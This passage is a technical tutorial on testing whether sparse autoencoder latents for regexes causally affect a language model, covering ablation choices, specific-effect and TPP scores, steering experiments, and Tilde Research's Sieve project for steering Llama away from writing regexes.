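*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows how much the two versions can differ, using a probe in place of the rest of the model. The researchers trained a mask to reproduce the probe's output and used it to choose 50 latents. Removing them flipped 32.7% of the probe's predictions when it read the SAE's reconstruction, but only 2.1% when it read the original activation with those latents' contributions subtracted.

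That result also points to a drawback of adding e back. If the error contains information about regexes, the model can still use it after the ablation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) test for this in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* by replacing the activation with its average plus e. They used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". They measured the logit difference, the log-probability of "Mary" minus that of "John", which averages about 3.3 in the unmodified model.

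Suppose the difference falls to 0.3 when the average replaces the whole activation, but only to 0.9 when we keep e (these numbers are also invented). The error then preserves 0.6 of the 3.0 that the model could lose, so the reconstruction's necessity score is 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.8. It makes sense to run this test for regexes before testing any group, because if the model still predicts regexes well without any of the latents, we would learn little about one group from a weak result for it.

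The choice between zero and the mean matters mostly for latents that fire often. A rare latent is at zero on nearly every token, so zero is a normal value for it. The latent from the probing example, however, averages 25 on regexes and 20 elsewhere. Setting it to zero removes 25, most of which is unrelated to regexes, while setting it to 20 removes only the difference of 5. Makelov and colleagues prefer the mean for a similar reason, because averaging over their prompts keeps the grammar that the prompts share and erases the particular names. For a regex group, the mean should come from code without regexes, since a mean over regex tokens would keep the regex signal in the latents everywhere.

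### The specific effect

The specific effect of a group G is the extra damage to its class:

S(G) = ΔL_class(G) − ΔL_other(G)

where each ΔL is the average rise in loss. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Latents removed | Rise on regex tokens | Rise on other tokens | Specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed regex group | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Matched random groups, on average | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
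| A group that damages everything | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The claimed group has a specific effect of 0.27 nats, compared with 0.02 for the random groups. If none of 99 random groups reaches 0.27, the p-value is 1/100. We need the random groups because regexes may be more fragile than other text, in which case removing any group would cause some excess damage.

Ablating the group in the last row hurts the model's performance on regexes as much as ablating the claimed group does, but it hurts performance on all other text almost as much. Ablating a range of a thousand assorted latents might have the same effect.

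The choice of "other tokens" can also produce a false success. If the 0.03 came from news articles, and the loss on code outside regexes rose by 0.26, the specific effect relative to code would be only 0.04, and we would have found a code group rather than a regex group. I would therefore report ordinary code and the near misses, such as file wildcards and date formats, separately from prose.

Ordinary matched groups are also a fairly weak control. They fire about as often as the claimed group overall but rarely inside regexes, so removing them leaves most regex tokens unchanged. A stricter control would use latents that fire just as strongly inside regexes but weren't labeled as regex latents, such as latents for brackets in any kind of text.

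### When an ablation misleads

A small specific effect doesn't prove that the model ignores the group, because other latents may supply the same information. Feature absorption makes this likely. For example, removing a number latent will do nothing on "911" if another latent supplies the number direction there. Similarly, if two latents are redundant, removing either one has little effect while the other remains. It therefore helps to add the latents whose decoder directions are most similar to those in the group, then repeat the ablation.

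Later layers can also compensate for an ablation. In the task with Mary and John, GPT-2 small has attention heads called backup name movers, which take over much of the copying when researchers disable the heads that mainly do it.

A model may also treat one side of a distinction as the default. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied how Pythia-70M chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are". Removing the latents for plural nouns from a plural subject made the model write singular verbs. The latents for singular nouns had less influence, and Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the absence of that mark. They found similar results in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating only the singular latents could therefore wrongly suggest that the model makes little use of whether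 a noun is singular or plural.

But a weak measured effect can also be accurate. In Pythia-70M, more latents fired on plural nouns than affected the verb. Likewise, some members of a claimed group may fire on regexes without affecting how the model processes them.

Large removals tend to produce the opposite error, overstating how much the model uses the group. Taking out a thousand latents may leave an activation unlike any that the later layers received in training. Most language models also rescale each activation before a layer reads it, which amplifies whatever remains after a large removal, including noise. The loss can then jump even if the later layers never used the group for anything specific. To check for this, we can compare the length of the changed activations with the normal range, and compare the rise in loss with the rise from removing random groups that change the activation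 by the same amount.

### Targeted probe perturbation

SAEBench includes an automatic test with a similar contrast between intended and unintended damage. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, introduced it as targeted probe perturbation (TPP). They train a linear probe for each of several classes and then rank the latents for each class by

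attribution = (d · P)(a_pos − a_neg)

Here d is the latent's decoder direction, P is the probe's list of weights, and a_pos and a_neg are the latent's average activations on the class and on other text. A latent with equal averages scores zero, even if its direction matches the probe. The ablation sets the N highest-ranked latents to zero and measures every probe's accuracy.

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which uses SAEBench's version and adds the reconstruction error back, defines the score as the average drop for the targeted probes minus the average drop for the others. With three classes and invented drops in accuracy, the results might be:

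| Latents removed | Regex probe | Word probe | Number probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regex | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Word | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Number | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

The targeted drops, on the diagonal, average 0.25. The other six average about 0.03, so the TPP score is about 0.22.

The probe usually reads the same layer as the SAE, so TPP doesn't run the rest of the model. A good score means that different latents carry the information about different classes, but not that the model uses that information, so TPP can't replace the loss measurement.

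TPP is also unreliable as a measure of SAE quality. Karvonen and colleagues removed up to 50 latents from SAEs on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and found that scores rose on average during training. Chanin trained other SAEs on layer 12 for longer and found that scores fell during training in all of them when 50 or more latents were removed. On artificial data with known features, TPP with ten latents had a correlation of −0.03 with how well an SAE recovered the true directions. Scores were also noisy. In a Gemma Scope SAE, the average score with 50 latents was 0.094, and two single runs had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful. Chanin recommends against using TPP to evaluate SAEs.

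That advice is about ranking SAEs. One could still fill in a table like the one above for a single claimed group, using the claimed latents instead of the ones the probe selects. But given this much noise, the table would need several seeds and a comparison with random groups.

### Raising the latents

The reverse test raises the group's latents on text without the class and checks whether class content appears in the output. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* scores steering by the share of generated texts that contain target words, such as words about weddings, and by the model's average loss on ordinary text under the same steering. The loss matters because strong steering can produce wedding words while making the model worse at predicting other text.

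For regexes, the experimenter should use prompts that can be solved in more than one way, such as "write a function that checks whether a string is a date". A program could then count how often the model passes a pattern to `re.search` or a similar function. It shouldn't count the word "regex", because the model might write about regexes without using any. The experimenter should also raise random groups by the same amount.

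Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce the steering results of Templeton and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, using the Llama Scope SAEs for all 32 layers. They reproduced the basic demonstration with latent 9463 in layer 18, which activates on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese. With a steering coefficient of 2, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. With a coefficient of −2, coffee disappeared from a sentence about a drink from Brazil at a Swedish breakfast.

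In the method Ronge and colleagues describe, a coefficient c changes a latent's activation from z to (1 + c)z, so c = −1 is ordinary ablation. At c = −2 the latent's contribution becomes negative, which never happens in normal use. The breakfast result is therefore weaker evidence that the model was using the latent than an ablation would be.

Some other latents also fired on text that their labels didn't cover. Latent 30028 in layer 29 had the automatic explanation "references to coffee", but it also fired on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues steered it with a coefficient of −20, a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". A latent labeled as being about exposure to hazards also fired on "exposure" in photography, and steering against it suppressed the word there too.

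In both cases the latent's effect on the output matched what it fired on, but the explanation was wrong. A test that used only coffee prompts would have confirmed the coffee label.

Ronge and colleagues also found that steering depended heavily on the layer and the coefficient. Steering early layers tended to produce chaotic output, steering late layers had little effect, and steering middle layers worked best. Their successful examples used coefficients between 2 and 15, so no single coefficient would have suited every latent. They conclude that steering is too fragile for safety-critical use. Their evidence, as they acknowledge, is a set of chosen examples, so it shows that these failures occur but not how often.

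Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, are more optimistic. They argue that the poor results for SAEs on AxBench, a steering benchmark, understate the method's performance, and that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. This disagreement is a reason to try several latents and steering strengths before concluding that a regex group has no effect. The chosen latents and strength then need to be tested on new prompts.

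### Steering a model away from regexes

At least one team has tried to put regex latents to practical use. Tilde Research built *sieve_coding*, a set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to stop a model from using regexes in code. Adam Karvonen, Dhruv Pai, Mason Wang and Ben Keigwin described the project in *Sieve*, a blog post from December 2024.

The problem came from Benchify, a company that used language models to write fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to look for bugs. Tests with regexes were more likely to raise false alarms than tests with simpler string methods, though the simpler tests covered less. Benchify had already tried better prompts and having a second model rewrite the answers, but neither solved the problem, and prompts that dealt with the regexes made the model neglect other instructions.

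Tilde Research trained TopK SAEs on layers 8, 10 and 12, using a billion tokens of Python code and related instructions. This took about nine hours on an A100 GPU. The data was so specialised that Tilde Research doesn't recommend the SAEs for general use, but it contained far more regexes than web text would.

The team used latents that detected regexes and, only when one fired, subtracted the part of the model's activation along that latent's decoder direction. This can remove more than ablating the latent does. In the earlier example with x = (3, 2), the regex latent had the direction (1, 0) and an activation of 2. Ablating it gives (1, 2). Subtracting everything along its direction gives (0, 2), which also removes anything other latents added along that direction.

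The main comparison was with directions from supervised probes, which the team trained on its own datasets and used for both detection and steering. The SAE latents did better. This supports the claims that the latents respond to regexes and that intervening on them changes whether the model writes regexes, but it doesn't support a claim about index ranges.

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher and a co-author of the TPP paper, thought that if the result held up, this would be the first known use of SAEs on a problem found in practice. He thought the latents had an advantage because clean training data for a regex probe is hard to collect and because the steering had small side effects. But he wasn't convinced that good data was so hard to make, and gave about a 30% chance that the team had been unlucky with its datasets. He wanted independent checks of this and of whether a simple prompt change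 would have been enough. He also guessed that larger models would follow the long instructions without steering.

The team hadn't tested the obvious alternative of discarding any output that contains a regex and generating it again. Karvonen agreed that this was a strong baseline and expected it to do well. He said it would probably have to discard whole blocks of code, because a model often commits to a regex several lines before writing it. Benchify had not put the steering into production at the time.
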